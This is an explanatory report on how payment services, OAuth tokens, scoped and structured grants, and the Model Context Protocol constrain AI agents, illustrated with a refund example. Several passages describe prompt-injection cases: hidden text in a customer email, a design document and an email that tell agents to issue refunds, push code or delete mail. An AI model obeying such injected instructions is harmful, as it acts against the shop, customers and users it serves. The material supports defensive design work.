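# The responsibility of third-party platforms and APIs for constraining AI agents

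## What happens when an AI agent connects to an outside service?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, whereas an ordinary chatbot only answers in text. Most of an agent's actions happen on computers that belong to somebody else. An agent that books a flight sends requests to an airline, and one that tidies an inbox sends them to a mail provider. These third parties are services, meaning systems that the agent connects to but its developer does not control. Other examples are code hosts, cloud platforms, shops and banks. A service's operator decides which requests to accept, so it can limit an agent even when the agent's developer has made a mistake. This raises the question of how much the operator ought to limit agents.

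Agents of this kind became available to ordinary consumers only recently. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) presented an early one, which navigated websites and asked its user to log in along the way. Meta released its personal agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and within a month and a half more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Usage figures are more informative, since many people set up accounts they don't go on to use. A few weeks after the launch, The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cited internal data showing that just over 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt a week. In late October Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts that a quarter of adopters used it daily. Osmonbekov's *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used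 Meta's Muse* (2026) reported that shopping was the most common use, with an average purchase above $200.

Dots, OpenAI's rival to Meta Muse, moved from a $100-a-month plan to a $20 one on 2 December 2026. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes assistants that browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user opens to them. These reports don't give the number of connected accounts. The closest evidence is a remark by Zuckerberg, reported in *ШІ Muse вже має понад 10 мільйонів користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). He said that Plaid, a company that links payment apps to bank accounts, had told Meta it had never seen such activity on its connector from any other service.

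### One refund, step by step

Suppose a lamp shop takes payments through Stripe and has an AI agent to help its support staff. A customer writes that her $40 lamp arrived broken, and a clerk tells the agent to refund her.

The agent software first assembles a long text containing the clerk's instruction, the shop's standing rules (say, that any refund over $100 needs a manager), the customer's email, and a description of the available tools, one of which creates refunds. It sends this text to the model. The model can only return text, so it cannot move money itself. It returns a short structured message that names the refund tool, the payment, and the amount of $40.

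Before acting on that message, the agent software may run its own checks or ask the clerk to confirm. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* (2026) says that ChatGPT asks for confirmation before it changes anything in an outside system. The agent software then attaches a credential and sends the request to Stripe's API, the interface through which Stripe receives requests from other software. An API is essentially a list of permitted operations, such as creating a refund or looking up a payment, each with an address and a set of details that the caller must supply.

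Stripe checks that the credential is genuine, that it covers refunds, and that the payment exists and has at least $40 left to refund. If so, Stripe issues the refund and sends a confirmation to the agent software, which passes it to the model, and the model tells the clerk. If Stripe refuses, the model receives the error message instead and may well try another way to complete the task.

Five parties had a hand in this, and none of them had the whole picture.

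| Party | In the example | What it can see | What it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | The company that trained the model | The text going into and out of the model, if it also runs the model | How the model tends to respond |
| Agent developer | The company that built the support agent | Potentially the whole exchange, on both sides of the model | The tools on offer, the confirmation steps, the handling of credentials |
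| Deployer | The lamp shop | Its own settings and records, and its Stripe account | The standing rules, and which credentials the agent gets |
| User | The clerk | The conversation | The instruction, and approval where the software asks for it |
| Service | Stripe | The credential, the request and the account's history | Whether the request takes effect |

One company or person can fill several of these roles. OpenAI makes both Dots and the models underneath, and someone who subscribes to Dots at home is both user and deployer. The model and the agent software are still separate. Forlini reports that in November OpenAI began routing different Dots tasks to different models to save computing power. A shop or bank that Dots contacts receives the same sort of request whichever model wrote it.

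The service sees little of this. According to OpenAI's whitepaper, an app connected to ChatGPT "receives only the information included in the specific outbound request". Stripe, likewise, would see that someone with the shop's credential wants a $40 refund on a certain payment. It wouldn't see the clerk's sentence or the customer's email.

### Keys and tokens

The simplest credential is an API key, a long string of characters that the account holder copies from the service's settings into the agent software. Many keys work for anyone who has them until somebody cancels them. In a talk that Stripe published, Pranav Punjabi retold a story from a developer's social media post. An AI coding agent had built the developer's startup and put the company's live Stripe key in the code of its public web page, where any visitor could read it. Attackers found the key and began using it to make calls against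 the account.

The damage from such a leak depends on what the key allows. Stripe offers a secret key, which gives full access to everything in the API, and a restricted key, which gives only the permissions that the account holder assigns to it. In its documentation, Stripe warns about the secret key: "An agent might do things you don't want in your account." Stripe's *API permissions reference* ties every operation in the API to at least one permission, so the lamp shop could issue a key that can only look up payments and create refunds. Stripe (2026) recommends restricted keys wherever possible but leaves the choice to the shop, telling customers that how they store, use and share keys "is ultimately in your hands".

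Security engineers call the rule behind this advice least privilege: a program should have only the permissions its task needs. The rule is hard to apply to an agent because the agent chooses how to do the task. To issue the same $40 refund, the refund agent could look up one customer's payment, or it could download a year of payments and search them. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, point out that a deployer can fit permissions exactly to a wasteful plan and still grant far more access than the task requires.

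Many organisations do not yet follow the advice. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% gave agents their own identities. The survey comes from Gravitee, a vendor in this market, so the exact numbers deserve some caution. When agents share a key, the service can tell from the key which account is calling, but not which agent.

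An access token is also a credential that a program presents with each request to show what it may do, but it usually expires soon, and the program gets it only after a user has agreed. The service's authorization server asks the user for consent and issues the token. Its resource server, which holds the data or carries out the action, checks the token on every request. When a business user connects an outside app to ChatGPT through OAuth, a standard for this process, the user consents on the outside service's own screen, and ChatGPT gets a token without seeing the password. OpenAI also keeps tokens out of the text that the model reads, which makes it harder for an attacker who misleads the model to get it to reveal one.

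### The API route and the browser route

The lamp shop's agent connected through the API with its own credential. An agent can also open the service's website in a browser, read the page and click the buttons as a person would. This works even on sites that offer no API, and without any agreement from the site's owner.

An agent using a browser gets access to an account through a session. When somebody logs in, the website leaves a marker in the browser and then treats any request carrying that marker as coming from that person. On 2 December, dots gained the ability to sign in to websites. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that they can use logins stored in ChatGPT's own password manager or in 1Password. The browser runs on OpenAI's computers. According to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026), the dot asks to sign in, the user checks the address and approves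 the login, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.

OpenAI says that with 1Password, the model never sees the user's password. But the logged-in session still lets the agent do more or less everything the user can do on the site. If the refund agent had used the clerk's login on Stripe's website, it could have done anything the clerk can do there, with no restricted key to limit it. The site may still ask for a password again before a sensitive step, as many banks do. The agent's developer sets the other limits, and the website has no control over them. For instance, purchases through OpenAI's Wallet feature need the user's approval, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) lists custom rules and a separate check before a dot acts.

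The customer may also have an agent. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of a dot that notices that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy and, once the user approves, starts a refund request. If the lamp shop received such a request, it would be both a deployer in its dealings with Stripe and a service to the customer's agent for the same sale.

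Meta expects agents to use the browser route less over time. Its finance chief, Susan Li, told analysts that the market would move "away from agents attempting to navigate every digital experience like a human", and Osmonbekov reports that Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for agents to deal directly with businesses' agents. Meta also has a commercial reason to want this shift, since it plans to charge businesses a fee on the sales Muse brings them. For now, services have to handle both agents that use a browser and agents that connect directly.

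### Telling the model and limiting the key

The shop's rule about refunds over $100 is only a sentence in the text the model reads. The model will usually follow the rule, but it may misread the order or lose track of the rule in a long task.

Someone may also get the agent to break the rule through prompt injection, which is text in material an agent reads that causes it to follow someone else's instructions. The email about the broken lamp could contain a line, in white text on a white background, telling the agent to refund every order the sender has placed since January. The model receives the clerk's instruction and the email as parts of one text and has to work out which of them has authority. OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions from the system and the developer above anything in a document. OpenAI's whitepaper reports that this has measurably raised their resistance, but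 it has not made them immune. According to Xcelcor, the company's position on Dots is that its protections against hidden instructions reduce the risk but do not remove it.

If the shop instead gives the agent a key that can look up payments but cannot create refunds, the refund will fail even if the email completely fools the model. The model generates the refund request and the software sends it, but Stripe rejects it because the key lacks permission, regardless of what led to the request. The sentence about $100 limits the agent's behaviour only as far as the model follows it, while the missing permission limits the agent's access whatever the model outputs.

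For this to work, the restricted key must be the only one the agent can reach. If the shop's secret key is in a file the agent can open, the restriction achieves very little. The service must also offer a permission that fits the job. Stripe's permissions apply to operations, so permission to issue refunds does not by itself limit the agent to refunding the lamp customer.

Ordinary code in the agent software can supply some of that detail. OpenAI lets a company's administrators restrict what goes into a request, for example so that an email tool accepts only recipients at approved domains. Such a rule also works whether or not the model follows its instructions. But it covers only requests that pass through that software, so it does not stop a thief who has copied the key and uses it elsewhere. The service checks every request from every agent and developer, which is the main argument for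 putting limits there.

The service has no information about what the user wanted. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The agent's system records the permission correctly, then reduces it to a credential that permits sending mail. If the summary goes to Bob, the mail service will find the credential valid and deliver the message. The service has made no error, because it never received Alice's name. A hijacked agent is no easier to detect. Otsuka and colleagues observe that its token is properly signed and passes every cryptographic check even while the agent follows an attacker's instructions.

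On other matters, the service has the best information of the five. Suppose the customer bought the lamp as part of a $120 order, and the agent requests a $40 refund but gets no reply. The agent cannot tell whether the customer has her $40. If it tries again, she may get $80, because enough of the payment remains to cover a second refund. Stripe's records show whether the first refund went through. A service can also recognise a repeated request and ignore it, provided that both attempts carry the same identifying number. That safeguard suits conventional software, which repeats the request exactly. Zhou and Zhang warn that an agent may instead rethink the task after a timeout and split the request or switch to a different tool. The service would then treat two $20 refunds with new identifying numbers as new requests.

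## How do scoped tokens limit an agent, and where do they fall short?

Stripe's restricted key limits the refund agent only if somebody at the shop creates the key, picks its permissions and stores it safely. With OAuth, the service does more of this work. It shows the user which permissions an agent wants and, if the user agrees, issues a token with those permissions. Each permission is called a scope, and a scope might let an agent read files but not delete them.

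### How an agent gets a token

*OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026) sets out a strict version of the process for agents. It is one author's proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth. It is not a standard, but it builds almost entirely on existing standards.

Suppose the lamp shop's owner wants to connect the support agent to the shop's payment service, which offers OAuth. The agent's developer has already registered the software with the service's authorization server, which gave it an identifier and recorded the web address to which users return after giving consent. The agent sends the authorization server a request containing the identifier, the return address, the scopes it requests and the service where it would use them. It also generates a secret, which it keeps, and includes a scrambled version in the request.

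The owner's browser then opens the payment service's page, where she logs in and reads a consent screen. Under Kumar's profile, the screen must show which agent is requesting access, who developed it, what the scopes would let it do and for how long. Automated rules may refuse or narrow the request, but they may not approve it in her place.

If she agrees, the authorization server sends her browser back to the return address with an authorization code. It doesn't send the token yet because other software may be able to read what passes through the browser. The agent software sends the code and the original secret directly to the authorization server, which scrambles the secret again and compares the result with the version it received at the start. Someone who had intercepted only the code would fail this comparison. If the two match, the server issues an access token and cancels the code.

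From then on, the agent software attaches the token to every request. For each request, the resource server checks that the token's signature is genuine, that the right authorization server issued it, that it is meant for this service, that it has not expired, and that its scopes cover the operation. Kumar's profile forbids services from accepting a token based on its signature alone.

The owner is involved only once, when she grants access at the consent screen, but the agent may use that access thousands of times for tasks she doesn't know about.

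### What each restriction prevents

A token's scope limits the kinds of operation an agent can perform. If the token covers only refunds, the agent's request to change the bank account that receives the shop's takings will fail.

A token's audience is the service meant to accept it. One authorization server often issues tokens for several services, such as a company's mail service and file store. An attacker who breaks into the file store and copies the tokens agents send to it could try them at the mail service too, but the mail service will reject them if their stated audience is the file store.

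Expiry limits how long a stolen access token is useful. It limits the agent itself much less, because the authorization server often also issues a refresh token, which the agent software can use to get a new access token without asking the user again. Kumar's profile requires the server to replace the refresh token at every use and treats reuse of an old one as a possible sign of theft.

An ordinary access token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. Kumar considers this especially dangerous with agents, because they may pass data through tools, logs, prompts and other programs, and a token can end up in any of them. The remedy is to bind the token to a key. The agent software creates a public and a private key and proves to the authorization server that it holds the private one. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For each request, the agent software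 uses the private key to make a new proof, which the resource server checks against the fingerprint. Somebody who finds the token in a log cannot use it without the private key.

Audience and key binding protect against other people using the agent's token, but not against an agent that follows an injected instruction, because the agent software holds the private key and will use it for whatever request the model produces. The main limit on a hijacked agent is therefore the token's scope, and how well that works depends largely on how precisely the service has defined it.

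A service's operator may also want to know who is acting. If the agent uses the clerk's own token, the payment service's records will show that the clerk issued the refund. This is called impersonation, and the service can identify only the user. Under delegation, it can identify both the user and the agent acting for them. An OAuth extension called token exchange supports delegation. The agent software submits a token that represents the clerk, proves its own identity, and gets back a new token that lists the clerk as the subject and the agent as the actor. *AI Agent Authorization Integration Framework* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers at Alibaba, Cisco and Okta, uses the same two fields. Recording both names does not by itself stop any request, but it lets the service cut off the agent without locking out the clerk, or set a lower refund limit for the agent than for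 the clerk.

### One refund with two kinds of permission

Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that the IETF published in 2023, let an agent request more specific permissions than a scope can express. The request contains a structured record whose fields the service defines, and the user approves that record. Kumar recommends using this format for financial limits and stating both the amount and the currency. Liu and colleagues go further and put a short policy in the record, such as a rule that the agent may add items to a cart if the amount is at most 50. The resource server then runs the policy on each request, while an ordinary scope can still set the outer limit.

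Suppose first that the support agent has a token with a scope called "refunds:write", which allows it to issue refunds. Then suppose that it has a structured grant for one order instead. The grant might look like this:

```
{
  "type": "refund",
  "order": "1042",
  "max_amount": "40.00",
  "currency": "USD"
}
```

The customer's order came to $120, including $40 for the broken lamp. The table shows how the payment service would respond to correct, mistaken and injected requests.

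| Request from the agent | With "refunds:write" | With the grant for order 1042 |
|---|---|---|
| $40 for the broken lamp, as the clerk intended | Accepted | Accepted |
| The full $120 on the same order | Accepted | Refused |
| $40 on a different customer's order | Accepted | Refused |
| All the sender's orders since January, as the injected email demands | Accepted | Refused, apart from up to $40 on order 1042 |
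| A second $40 on the same order, after the first request timed out | Accepted | Depends on how the service counts |
| $25 instead of $40 | Accepted | Accepted |
| $40 for a lamp that arrived intact | Accepted | Accepted |
| A new bank account for the shop's takings | Refused | Refused |

The structured grant prevents most of the damage the injected email could do. If the service applies the $40 maximum to each request separately, however, a repeated refund gives the customer $80. To prevent that, the service has to treat $40 as a total and keep count of what it has already paid out under the grant. No grant of this kind helps with the intact lamp, because the payment service has no information about the lamp's condition.

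Who supplies the $40 figure also matters. The email doesn't affect it if the clerk types it into a form. But if the model reads the email before drafting the permission request, the injected line may change the amount to $120, and the clerk would have to notice the error on the consent screen.

The other drawback is that each grant covers a single order, so a support desk that handles 200 refunds a day would need 200 grants a day. The shop could instead approve a standing rule that allows refunds of up to $40 on any order, but an injected instruction could then trigger refunds on other customers' orders again, up to $40 each.

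### Passing a weaker token to a helper agent

Agents increasingly give parts of a task to other agents. The shop's support agent might ask a helper to read the customer's email, look at the photograph of the lamp and find the matching order. If the support agent shares its own token, the helper, which reads text from strangers, can also issue refunds.

Attenuation means passing on a token that is weaker than one's own. The support agent could use token exchange to get a second token that only permits looking up orders and expires in five minutes. Kumar's profile requires the authorization server to refuse any exchange request that includes a scope missing from the original token. Another design, the macaroon, lets the holder add restrictions to a token directly, such as a $100 limit. The service honours the token only if every restriction is met, and later holders cannot remove any.

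Plain OAuth was not built for such chains, because it provides for only one user, one program and one service, not a second program that takes on part of the first one's work. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that it handles a single step of delegation well, but that no deployed standard lets a service verify a chain of several steps. Ibrahim and Li (2026) add in *Overlaying Governance* that a chain needs several nested tokens, whose contents can't be changed once the server has issued them. If the shop's owner cancels the support agent's access, the helper's token may keep working until it expires. Kumar recommends that servers cancel all tokens derived from a cancelled one, but leaves the method to each implementer.

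Cancellation can also cut off too much access. Two agents may share a helper, and the shop may want to stop only one of the agents. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that tracks which agent delegated to which and keeps a shared helper's access active as long as at least one valid chain of permission leads to it.

Ibrahim and Li's own proposal also stores delegations in a live graph, which the service or company checks on every request. An agent may open a folder only if, at that moment, a chain of valid delegations leads back to a person who may open it, and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the folder belongs to. Each delegation can have its own conditions, such as an expiry time. The framework adds these rules to an organisation's existing permission system without changing what people may do.

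Their example is a team of coding agents. Alice, a developer, delegates to a planner, which lets one helper read documents and another write to the code repository. A design document contains a hidden instruction to push the repository's contents to production. The document reader cannot comply because it only has permission to read. But if its summary repeats the instruction and the planner passes it on to the coding helper, every check will succeed, because that helper has permission to write. Attenuation limits each agent separately, so it offers less protection when a deceived agent can persuade another that has permissions it lacks.

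Ibrahim and Li proved that, under their rules, any access an agent gets traces back through a valid chain and an active session to a person who has the same access. They also timed access checks on synthetic versions of Google Drive's and Slack's permission systems. The median check took under 7 milliseconds even on the largest, which had about 786,000 recorded relationships. The mean time was up to 2.2 times as high as without the agent rules, because some checks were much slower than the rest. The framework assumes a central authority that all the agents can reach and that intercepts all their requests. A company can arrange this for its own systems more easily than a consumer can for an airline, a bank and a mail provider.

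### A scope describes an operation and leaves out the task

Even with a single agent, a scope usually covers much more than the user asked for. This is the central criticism in *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). When a user tells an agent to "transfer $100 to Bob", the bank can only ask the user whether the agent may make transfers. The user must then either allow transfers in general, to anyone and any number of times, or give up on the task.

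Sharma and colleagues argue that narrower scopes, such as transfers up to $500, don't solve the problem. The service would need a separate scope for every combination of recipient and amount. Some amounts also aren't determined when the user gives consent, as when the task is to pay a quarter of a future card balance. And a $500 limit would still let the agent pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

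Rich Authorization Requests address part of this criticism, since they can specify a $100 payment to Bob. Sharma and colleagues accept that, but object that the user has to approve a separate grant for each call and that every value must be known in advance. These objections matter little for a single payment to a known person, but they matter more for a task with six calls, each of which depends on the previous result.

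In practice, many services offer permissions far broader than the task requires, even where the details are known. *OAuthHub* (2026) examined apps that connect to Google accounts, with no agents involved. Doodle, a scheduling site, only needs to know when a user is free, but it retrieved whole calendar entries, including titles and descriptions, and then filtered them itself. The study takes this as a sign that Google's scopes are too coarse. Canvas, which students use to hand in assignments, asked for permission to see, edit, create and delete all of a user's Google Drive files so that it could list them.

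Choosing the narrowest available scope can also be harder than the rule of least privilege suggests. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, compared the permissions that Microsoft and Google publish for their APIs. Xu built tasks from groups of related operations, listed the sets of permissions sufficient for each task, and checked whether one set allowed only what all the others also allowed. About 30% of the tasks on Microsoft Graph, the API for Microsoft's office services, had no such set, compared with about 3% for Google.

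In one of the Google cases, a task only reads basic information about a project in BigQuery, a database service, and either of two permissions is enough. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to data. The other is read-only but allows 565 operations across 27 services. Which is safer depends on whether the user is more worried about damage or disclosure. Xu generated the tasks from the companies' tables, so the percentages don't measure how often real agents meet this problem, but they do show that "use the smallest permission" is an incomplete instruction.

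### Choosing permissions for each task

One improvement is to keep the existing scopes but select them more carefully. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) built *MiniScope*, a program that sits between the agent and the services. The agent submits a list of the API calls it intends to make. MiniScope looks up which scopes would permit each call, and a solver finds the combination that covers them all with the lowest total weight, where a scope that allows more operations has a higher weight. If the user hasn't yet granted those scopes, MiniScope prompts the user to allow them once, for the session or always, or to refuse.

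MiniScope holds the real credentials and forwards only the calls that fit the granted scopes. In one example, a user asks an agent to answer an email that contains an instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan. MiniScope then has to ask the user for permission to delete mail, and the user, who never requested the deletion, can refuse.

Zhu and colleagues compared the solver with language models that had the same lists of scopes. They used requests that a language model had written for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack, Dropbox and Zoom. The commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, found the best combination of scopes 70–83% of the time, and open models 20–34%. Newer models did better on a related but easier task, in which Xu gave six frontier models lists of sufficient permissions to choose from. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they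 avoided a permission that was plainly broader than necessary. But in 22.1% of decisions, they passed over an option that was at least as good as the one they chose on all four of Xu's measures of risk, such as the number of services a permission reached.

Zhu and colleagues also used the solver to compare the permissions that ChatGPT and Claude requested for their connections to other services with those the advertised functions needed. Six of the nine connections requested more permissions than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connection, for instance, requested scopes that covered 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra operations included changing and deleting mail, although the product offered only reading. These findings date from December 2025, and the companies may have changed the connections since.

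MiniScope added only 1–6% to the time an agent took, but it can't limit an agent more finely than the service's scopes allow. Once a user has allowed an agent to send email, MiniScope will not stop an injected instruction from changing the recipient. Because it compares permissions by counting operations, in Xu's BigQuery case it would favour the permission that can change data over the read-only one that covers more operations, which is a debatable choice. Like any limit in software on the agent's side, it covers only the requests that pass through that software.

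### Checking a request against the task itself

Sharma and colleagues propose a more thorough change, in which the task replaces the scope. In their system, PAuth, the user signs the text of the task, and every service involved receives a copy. In their main example, the user wants to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000. A language model at Chase translates the text into a short program. Conventional software then extracts from the program a description of the transfer Chase should expect, including the recipient, the condition and the formula for the amount. Sharma and colleagues call this description a slice.

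Chase doesn't have the Citi balance and can't rely on the agent to report it honestly. Citi therefore returns the balance in a signed envelope that also records which request produced it, and the agent attaches the envelope to its transfer request. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that the balance is over $1,000, and divides it by four. If the balance is $1,200, Chase accepts only a transfer of $300 to Citi. If an injected instruction makes the agent request $301, or send the $300 to someone named John, Chase stops and asks the user. Chase's model receives only the task and a description of the available tools, not the web pages and emails in which injected instructions usually arrive.

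To test PAuth, the researchers adapted AgentDojo, a set of tasks for studying prompt injection, and added shopping tasks to make 100 in total. They also constructed 634 wrong calls by changing amounts or recipients, using tools the task didn't need, or skipping a condition. PAuth accepted all 100 tasks without prompting the user and blocked all 634 wrong calls. Because of how they work, ordinary OAuth scopes would let through every call that changed only the amount or recipient.

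The perfect score on legitimate tasks applies to versions the researchers rewrote to fill in missing details. With the original wording, only 71 of the 100 tasks went through without a question. One original task asks the agent to add a new colleague to "the necessary channels" on Slack, and the rewritten version lists the channels. People tend to write instructions like the original, so the lower figure is probably closer to everyday use.

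When PAuth "blocks" a call, it asks the user, who may still approve it, so the protection is weaker if the user approves without reading. An attacker could also target the step before the services receive the task. When a task refers to something in a file or message, Sharma and colleagues suggest that the agent fill in the detail and ask the user to confirm the new text. If a malicious email supplies the attacker's address, the agent may put it into the text, and the user has to notice. The paper's security argument assumes that users carefully review every task they submit.

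At the lamp shop, a clerk who writes "refund her" would gain little, because the payment service can't identify "her" without the email and would have to request clarification. If the clerk writes "refund $40 on order 1042", the instruction replaces the structured grant, and the clerk skips the separate consent screen.

### Permissions that arrive after the check

A request can match the user's task and still leave the agent with more power than anyone intended. Suppose a user allows an agent to spend $20 on one rented computer that can only read certain data. In *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) describe a case in which the price, order and delivery are all correct, but the computer comes with an administrator's credential. Checks on the purchase don't reveal this, because the extra power comes from the credential the provider sends back. Spending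 limits can also miss the problem. An agent could sign up for four free computers when the task allowed one, or return a purchase for a refund while its credential still works.

Some services already guard against part of this. Amazon's cloud platform requires one permission to start a computer and another to give it a role and the access that comes with that role. Zhu and Wang want a version that works across providers. In their design, any resource the agent acquires first goes into quarantine, where the agent cannot use it. A separate program reads the provider's records to find out what the resource can do. A second check then considers the resource together with everything the agent has already acquired and compares the result with the task's limits. If the resource passes, the agent gets an indirect handle to it, never the raw credential, and later uses go through further checks.

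In tests across five kinds of resource, the system accepted all 20 safe sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a test with Docker, a common tool for running programs in isolation, two safe cases ran to completion and none of 16 unsafe ones led to an unauthorised start. The researchers wrote these cases themselves, so the results show that the design behaves as specified but are weaker evidence about attacks nobody anticipated. The guarantees also hold only if every acquisition and every later use passes through the system, and if providers supply authentic and complete information about what they have delivered. Zhu and Wang examined 32 units of existing specifications and similar material, and no single unit contained everything the second check needs.

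### What these repairs cost

The most visible burden falls on users, who may have to approve an agent's calls. Zhu and colleagues found that some agent products ask about every call, some ask only about risky actions, some ask once when the user connects a service, and some never ask. Asking about every call gives the user the most control in principle, but people tire of it and begin to approve without reading. In AuthBench, the test set for PAuth, 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls and 26 needed at least five, and some of those calls contained intermediate values that the user could not have judged. MiniScope asks fewer questions by grouping operations, but in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it still asked for confirmation on 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was.

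The rules for an agent's permissions are also hard to write. Policy languages can be very exact, but as Zhu and colleagues note, writing a correct policy takes expertise, and rules written in advance often don't fit what an agent ends up doing. A model could write the policy for each task instead, but *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cites a study in which frontier models left out permissions that the task needed and granted sensitive ones that it didn't. Telling the model to be stricter would reduce the unneeded permissions but probably make it leave out more of the needed ones.

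Services would have to change the most. To accept key-bound tokens, a service must check a proof on each request. To honour a structured limit, it must define the fields, enforce them, and in cases like the repeated refund keep a running total. PAuth would require each service to run a language model on every task, at $0.002 to $0.038 per task in the tests, exchange keys with other services, and provide a way to question the user. The user would also lose some privacy, because every service involved would see the text of the task. The payment service, for example, must read the clerk's instruction to check a request against it.

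Adoption has barely begun. Kumar reported that as of 30 August 2026, his company's software did not yet meet the profile he had written. Among other things, it did not check the key proof when an agent used its token, the step that makes a stolen copy useless. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources and found few documented systems that reliably trace an agent's actions to a person, keep them within what that person delegated, and let the person contest them afterwards.

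Services could adopt some of these measures gradually. Sharma and colleagues suggest that banks and other sensitive sites build PAuth in directly, while organisations that use less sensitive services run a proxy. This program would check each request against the task and then forward it with an ordinary OAuth token, so those services would not have to change. But the proxy would hold the broad tokens, and anyone who took control of it could use them in full.

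## What do tool protocols require of the services that agents call?

Many services have adopted a shared protocol for dealing with agents, with its own rules about permission, though few have adopted the repairs above. The most widely used protocol is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic published in November 2024 and the Linux Foundation now hosts.

A service that supports MCP runs an MCP server, a program that lists the tools it offers, describes each one in plain language for the model, and carries out the agent's calls. The agent software contains a matching MCP client. Because every server works the same way, a developer can connect an agent to a new service without writing code for that service's API. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* puts the number of servers in Anthropic's directory for Claude at over 950. Austin Parker of Honeycomb, a software-monitoring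 company, said in the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) that agents now make nearly 20% of the company's interactive queries each month.

### From the first call to a token

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* is the chapter of the specification that applies OAuth to these connections. The current revision dates from 28 July 2026.

Say the lamp shop's payment service runs an MCP server, and the support agent connects to it for the first time. The agent software tries to look up a payment without a token, and the server refuses:

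```
HTTP/1.1 401 Unauthorized
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.pay.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource",
  scope="payments:read"
```

The code 401 means that the request needs a valid credential. The reply also includes the scope the request needs and the address of a short document about the server. That document names the authorization server that issues tokens for the service. The agent software then fetches the authorization server's description, which shows where to send the user for consent and which security features the authorization server supports. If those features don't include PKCE, the check in which the agent software proves that it holds the original secret, the software must stop.

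The agent software also needs an identifier, but its developer may never have registered with this payment service. MCP's preferred identifier is a web address. The developer publishes a page there with the software's name and permitted return addresses, and the authorization server reads it. An older method, Dynamic Client Registration, lets the software register itself on the spot, often without proving who made it.

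The shop's owner then sees the consent screen. The agent software must name the MCP server where it will use the token, both in its authorization request and when it exchanges the authorization code. An authorization server that supports this feature ties the token to that one MCP server. The agent software then repeats its original call with the token attached, and the payment service returns the payment.

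### Asking for more permission during a task

The clerk now asks for the $40 refund. The token only covers looking up payments, so the server refuses again, with a different code:

```
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="refunds:write",
  resource_metadata="https://mcp.pay.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource"
```

This reply starts step-up authorization. The agent software reads the missing scope, adds it to the scopes it has already requested, and sends the user back to the consent screen with the combined list. If the user agrees, the software gets a new token and tries the refund again. It should stop retrying after a few failures.

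Step-up authorization lets an agent start with very little access and get more only when a task requires it. The server may also base the required scope on the details of the request. The payment service could therefore let the shop require an extra scope, which only a manager's login could grant, for refunds over $100. The service would then enforce the shop's written rule even if the model ignored it.

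However, permissions accumulate. Once the clerk has approved refunds for the broken lamp, the agent keeps that permission when it reads the next customer's email, and the procedure has no step for giving it back. An injected instruction can also trigger a step-up, as the clerk's request did. The 403 reply includes the missing scope but not the reason for the request, so a clerk busy with refunds might well approve it.

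A server can instead ask the user about a single action, such as whether to delete three files. It returns the question in place of a result, and the agent software repeats the call with the answer attached. The July revision rebuilt this feature so that it no longer needs an open connection. Inian Parameshwaran of Supabase, a database company, told the Model Context Protocol project that the company's tools could now ask for confirmation before running a query that would delete data. The answer doesn't grant lasting permission, but it comes back through the agent software, so the service can't verify that a person gave it.

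### Binding rules and recommendations

In the specification, "MUST" marks a binding rule and "SHOULD" marks a recommendation. The table lists the main rules and recommendations for services, from the authorization chapter and Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026).

| Subject | Binding | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Check that each token is meant for this server, and refuse all others | Issue access tokens that expire soon |
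| Refusals | Answer an invalid or expired token with a 401 | Name the scopes that the request needs, all at once |
| Consent | Return users only to an address registered in advance | Add a warning if the address is on the user's own computer |
| Other services | Never forward the agent's token to another API | |

The binding rules govern who may use a token and where, but let the service decide how much the token allows. A payment service with a single scope for all its operations could satisfy every rule in the table and never need to send the 403 reply, because any valid token would permit every operation. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that the agent software request only the scopes it needs.

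Authorization is optional in MCP. A server on the web that offers it should follow the specification's authorization chapter, but a server that accepts every caller still conforms to the specification. This is reasonable because some servers, such as one that searches public documentation, have nothing to protect, and a login would only get in the way.

The rules also don't cover local servers, which are programs that run on the user's own computer and exchange messages directly with the agent software. Under the specification, these programs should instead take their credentials, typically an API key, from the computer's settings. If the lamp shop connected to Stripe this way, the permissions on its restricted key would still apply, but there would be no consent screen or step-up. The local program would also have the same access to the computer as the agent software. Model Context Protocol's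 *Security Best Practices* therefore puts the main duty on the agent's developer. Software that installs local servers with one click must first show the user the exact command it will run.

### Why a server may not pass on a token

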